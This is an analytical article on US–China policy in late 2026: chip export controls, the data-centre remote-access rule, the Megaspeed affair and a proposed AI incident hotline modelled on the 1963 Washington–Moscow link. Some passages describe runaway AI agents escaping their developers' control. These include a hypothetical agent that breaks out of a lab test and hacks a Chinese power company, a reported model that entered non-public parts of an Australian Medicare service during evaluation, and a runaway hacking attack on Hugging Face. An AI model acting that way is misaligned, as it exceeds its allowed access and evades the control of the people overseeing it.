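On 12 November, Greer told CNBC that export controls "are important to us". The remark circulated on X as a one-line headline, without the question or the rest of his answer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USTR Greer signals no softening on export controls for chips* (2026) took it to mean that the administration would not loosen the chip rules as part of a trade deal. That may be right, but the remark alone doesn't show it. A government can still bargain with something it calls important, and may get more in return by calling it important.

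Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day. He had come under scrutiny for his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Megaspeed also serves Chinese companies remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, so the chips they use never have to enter China.

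Four days later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such arrangements. It took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (local time). A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers computing power for companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and for those whose ultimate parent is based in one.

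Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. The H200 licensing policy uses the same score, which puts the limit at roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A Malaysian data centre would stay below the limit if it rented 500 H200s to a Chinese company, but not if it rented out 1,000. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings that they run as a single system.

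The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an operator bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement but not from reporting.

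The rule did tighten export controls, although it also formally repealed most of a Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide, which the administration had not been enforcing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the "first good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes in the controls, according to a CNN report summarised in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

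The administration issued the data-center chip rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Officials expected China to be angry and were preparing for a response, though some thought Beijing would wait until Trump had left. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry warned the next day of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. The administration could easily have held the rule back for a week to protect the trade relationship, and its decision not to is the best support for Greer's position from these months.

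However, the scandal probably influenced the timing more than principle did. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang affair. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported beforehand that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Officials who had long waited for the rule had a strong new domestic reason to publish it, regardless of the president's travel plans.

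The data-centre rule could still become a bargaining chip. Chinese experts quoted by Ma a week before it came out had already urged Washington not to use new restrictions as leverage. The affiliates rule is a precedent. The Commerce Department issued it on security grounds, China protested, and a month later the president agreed to suspend it. The data-centre rule would be easy to soften. The public can comment on it until 19 January, nine days after the truce ends, and the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

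### The trade negotiators' part in the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes its own rules, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

CNN's sources said the Commerce Department had resisted the restrictions for some time, while Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer pushed for them. If so, Bessent and Greer, who negotiated with He Lifeng in September, were among the strongest supporters of tighter chip controls by November.

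Greer's support for tighter controls makes his September statement more believable. He had no wish to offer China looser ones, and "crown jewels" sounds like his real opinion rather than a line for television. But his support also weakens another explanation, that chips were absent from the talks because trade negotiators have nothing to do with them. Greer cannot sign a licence, but he evidently has a say in the licensing rules, and Bessent's department wrote one of them. The same people handle both trade and chip controls, so they keep the two apart by choice and could decide to negotiate them together.

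### Trump on the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick

Bessent and Lutnick had argued over Megaspeed before the rule appeared. CNN reported that at a White House Situation Room meeting in early November, Bessent challenged Lutnick over the Commerce Department's reluctance to designate Megaspeed a potential national security threat. Bessent later said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

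Reporters asked Trump about the quarrel on 16 November, as he was leaving for Asia. He said the two men had "two different views" and that one of them "wants to be friendly with China". He said Lutnick "might have delayed" acting on Megaspeed because moving sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". Trump added that the United States had a very good relationship with China and that he understood both sides.

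The president said that an official may have held back a chip restriction to protect relations with Beijing, and he defended the delay. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that export controls are separate from trade. China made no concession in return, so it was not bargaining in the strict sense. But if officials hold back controls for fear of upsetting a truce, the truce affects the controls even when nobody mentions them in the negotiations.

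Trump may have been guessing at Lutnick's motives, or being kind to him. That evening, the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different history in a joint statement quoted by ABC News. They said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. After American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, the Justice Department took over the criminal case. By their account, the investigation was progressing and Commerce was not holding back to avoid offending China. The account does not explain why Commerce resisted a wider rule on data centres.

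Lawmakers have also asked about Lutnick's family business. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick ran for decades before handing it to his sons, has worked with data centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients. This connection is another reason to be careful with Trump's explanation of the delay, though it does not establish a motive.

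### Congress and who controls the controls

By mid-November, a bipartisan bill on AI chips and chipmaking equipment looked likely to pass within weeks. The House had already passed another bill, from the New York Republican Michael Lawler, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China.

Bessent opposed new legislation. On 15 November, the day before his department released a new rule, he said on Fox News, "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced."

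Bessent's objection matters here because a law would give Congress control over the limits on AI chips. The administration can quickly suspend a Commerce Department rule, as it did with the affiliates rule, but a president who wanted to offer Xi relief from limits set by law would first have to persuade Congress. Bessent may simply have thought that a new law would be slow or badly drafted. But it would also keep the administration from trading the controls away on its own, which is what some members of Congress want.

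The bills show that many lawmakers do not trust the administration to keep chips out of a deal, but not that it was offering any, so they neither support nor weaken Greer's claim. Congress remained interested in the issue after Trump's trip. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about how Nvidia's chips may have reached China and how many did (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

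### Trump's remarks during and after the Shenzhen meeting

In Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, because by then "they'll have something else". *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) notes that his term ends in January 2029, so his successor may make the decision.

Trump's condition for selling Blackwells was that Nvidia should have a better chip, and he did not ask China for anything in exchange. In that sense the remark supports Greer, since it treats the limit as a way to keep a technological lead. But it also makes the limit sound less permanent. Trump was telling the Chinese, in China and in the week he met Xi, that they could expect the chips eventually. Even if he was only commenting on Nvidia's product cycle, Beijing could take the remark as a friendly gesture.

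Trump was more ambiguous at a press conference on 20 November, back in Washington. A reporter asked whether, after meeting Xi, he was considering easing the export bans on chips. Trump answered, "We're talking about a very comprehensive deal with China." He said only later that the United States wanted to sell only older chips and would not mind "if none go". He added that if Americans did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own (AsiaOne).

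Trump's first answer is ambiguous. He often responds to a narrow question with a broad boast, and he may have wanted to talk about the deal rather than the chips. But he could easily have said that chips were not part of it, as Greer had said in September, and he did not. If a "comprehensive" deal includes technology, it could cover older chips while excluding Blackwells. His answer leaves open whether chips will be part of future bargaining, but it is not evidence of whether they were part of it in September.

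Beijing may not value older chips much anyway. Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China because of Chinese import restrictions. If China wanted technology concessions in a wider deal, it would more likely ask for a longer suspension of the affiliates rule, a softer data-centre rule or easier access to chipmaking equipment.

Analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group also thought the administration had not settled the matter. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), they described a choice between a "transactional approach" to China and robust enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power, and thought the administration was more likely to take a path between the two than to choose either. They would have had no reason to describe bargaining as an option if the administration had clearly ruled it out.

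### Greer at Harvard

Greer discussed chip export controls with Jason Furman at Harvard on 3 December. Furman's summary lists the topic but doesn't give Greer's answer, so it is unclear from the summary whether Greer repeated his September position.

Describing his job that evening, Greer said the United States can respond with tariffs or limits on access to its market when other countries break their commitments. He did not mention export controls. The omission fits his view that they belong to national security, and his description accurately reflects his own office's powers. It is less accurate about the truce he helped to extend, in which the United States holds back an export control while China keeps its side of the deal.

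## A line of communication on AI

Greer said the negotiators discussed how the two governments could reach each other if something went wrong with an AI system. No government has a department of AI, he told Al Jazeera on 25 September, so it can be unclear "who do you call when you have an issue". He compared the proposed contact to a Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House, and said American and Chinese representatives planned to meet on AI again within the next month. He said the negotiators were not discussing advanced chips.

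*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* quotes Greer as calling the Cold War link the "red zone". He probably said "red phone", which sounds similar and is the popular name for the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

### What the two governments agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI that week, during the latest round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said it was their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps explain why a trade negotiator was answering questions about AI. The two governments had also met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but no second round followed.

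Bessent gave more detail than Greer. He told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted to start work on protocols so that both sides would share an understanding of the main risks, such as non-state actors and runaway agents. Runaway agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and escape their developers' control.

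The White House and the Chinese government then used almost the same words to announce the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in two places. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so Greer may simply have meant AI when he spoke on CNBC of a race for "superintelligence, or AI". The White House said the two presidents had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

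The other difference is the date of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The American wording allows for a meeting in October, as Greer had suggested, but the Chinese wording does not. Bessent had told CNBC that officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months.

Neither version limits what either country may build. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so a serious AI incident might eventually involve two separate channels.

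### How the 1963 hotline worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev could take hours to arrive because staff had to encode, send and translate them. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

The hotline carried typed messages rather than phone calls. Teleprinters sent the text by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Written messages gave the leaders time to think and reduced the risk that an interpreter's mistake would make a crisis worse. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the White House, and operators sent regular test messages to check the link.

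Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Greer's comparison works best for this kind of call, in which one government explains an alarming event before the other misreads it.

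### What would prompt a call

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a laboratory in California and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American addresses, and officials in Beijing might conclude that the US government had ordered it. A quick warning that the agent had escaped could prevent retaliation.

Something similar has already happened in Australia, a friendly country. OpenAI said one of its models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service there during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Bessent mentioned another case, a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform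 for open-source AI tools. He held OpenAI's management responsible, rather than "a bunch of agents" (an approximate translation from the Chinese report).

It is unclear whether either incident would have been serious enough for an alert if the target had been Chinese. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, one of them could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

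The 1963 memorandum had a similar gap, since it reserved the hotline for emergencies but did not define the term. The two governments had no agreement to notify each other immediately of certain accidents involving nuclear weapons until they signed one in 1971. An AI channel could also start with a vague threshold, but officials in 1963 had a clearer idea of what they feared. AI incidents could range from a stolen model to a failure in a hospital's software, and many would look like ordinary computer crime at first.

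Bessent's concern about non-state actors raises a further difficulty. Many Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might not know until Washington called. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but in this case the victim's government would have to call to ask for help.

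### Who would answer

The 1963 memorandum required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, who also controlled its nuclear weapons. Private companies run most advanced AI models, so in the power-company example the laboratory would probably know about the escape before the White House. The laboratory would have to tell the government, and an official would then have to decide whether to warn Beijing.

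Greer's question about whom to call applies in both capitals. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, but the Commerce Department's standards agency has tested AI models, and the National Security Council would expect to be involved in any crisis. In Beijing, the commerce ministry speaks for the trade mechanism that hosted the first session, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel.

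The official at the other end also has to take the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. A permanently staffed text link like the hotline would partly avoid this problem, because the message would arrive even if nobody in Beijing wanted to talk.

### What could be shared without revealing capabilities

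A useful warning about the power company could be short. It could include when the agent had escaped, which internet addresses it was using and whether the laboratory had stopped it. The Chinese engineers could block those addresses without knowing which model it was or how it had been trained. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

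Even from this warning, Beijing would learn that an American company had a model capable of breaking into a power company, perhaps before its developer had announced it. If the Americans explained how the agent got in, China would also learn of a software flaw that it could exploit elsewhere. American officials might therefore be tempted to wait and see whether anyone noticed the intrusion.

Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. In 1967, Soviet ships near the American fleet could watch where Johnson's aircraft went, but it may be much harder to establish from computer records who instructed an AI agent. The hotline was useful to two governments that deeply distrusted each other, so distrust alone would not make an AI channel worthless. An alert would be more believable if it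 helped to stop the intrusion and arrived before the victim had found it.

### Human control and Trump's resistance to limits

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His stated reason was to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again spoke against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

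The two presidents' positions were closer than this suggests. Xi's statement did not commit China to any particular limit, and Al Jazeera noted that both men had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development. China's best models are some months behind the American ones, so Xi may have a competitive reason to favour restraint.

Trump could accept an incident channel without giving up his position because a warning does not restrict what American companies build. The rest of the dialogue may be harder for him. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Officials can compare tests without requiring companies to use them. But for an alert system to be dependable, companies would have to report serious incidents to the government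 quickly, and if they did not do so voluntarily, Washington would need the sort of rule that Trump has resisted.

### What happened in November

Greer expected a meeting within a month, but it does not seem to have taken place in that time. On 10 November, more than six weeks after his interview, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. A week later, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the next exchange.

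Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer communication on AI's security risks and repeated that humans must stay in control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account doesn't mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

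Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but human involvement could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a list of targets drawn up by AI. The Chinese account includes Xi's general principle but no military agreement, so the details depend on Bessent's description.

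BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on managing AI safety. This report is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules the same day, and may loosely describe the military agreement.

It remains unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange. Bessent did not mention a separate session in the remarks AsiaOne carried. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The caption may have been out of date, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants or conclusions from a separate meeting by early December.

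### Whether the dialogue had achieved anything

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, The Next Web ran a headline saying the previous Trump–Xi AI talks "produced nothing". After the visit, ChinaFile credited the summit with launching the AI dialogue. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the presidents had agreed in May to begin talks, but by late September officials had held a first session and the governments had promised an incident channel. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

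The channel can do that only once it works. The Soviet and American governments opened their hotline ten weeks after signing the memorandum. The same interval after the Washington summit ended in about early December. As of 10 November, Bessent was still describing the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 negotiators had settled the cable route and the equipment before they signed, whereas the US and Chinese governments announced the AI channel in September 2026 before publicly settling who would answer it.
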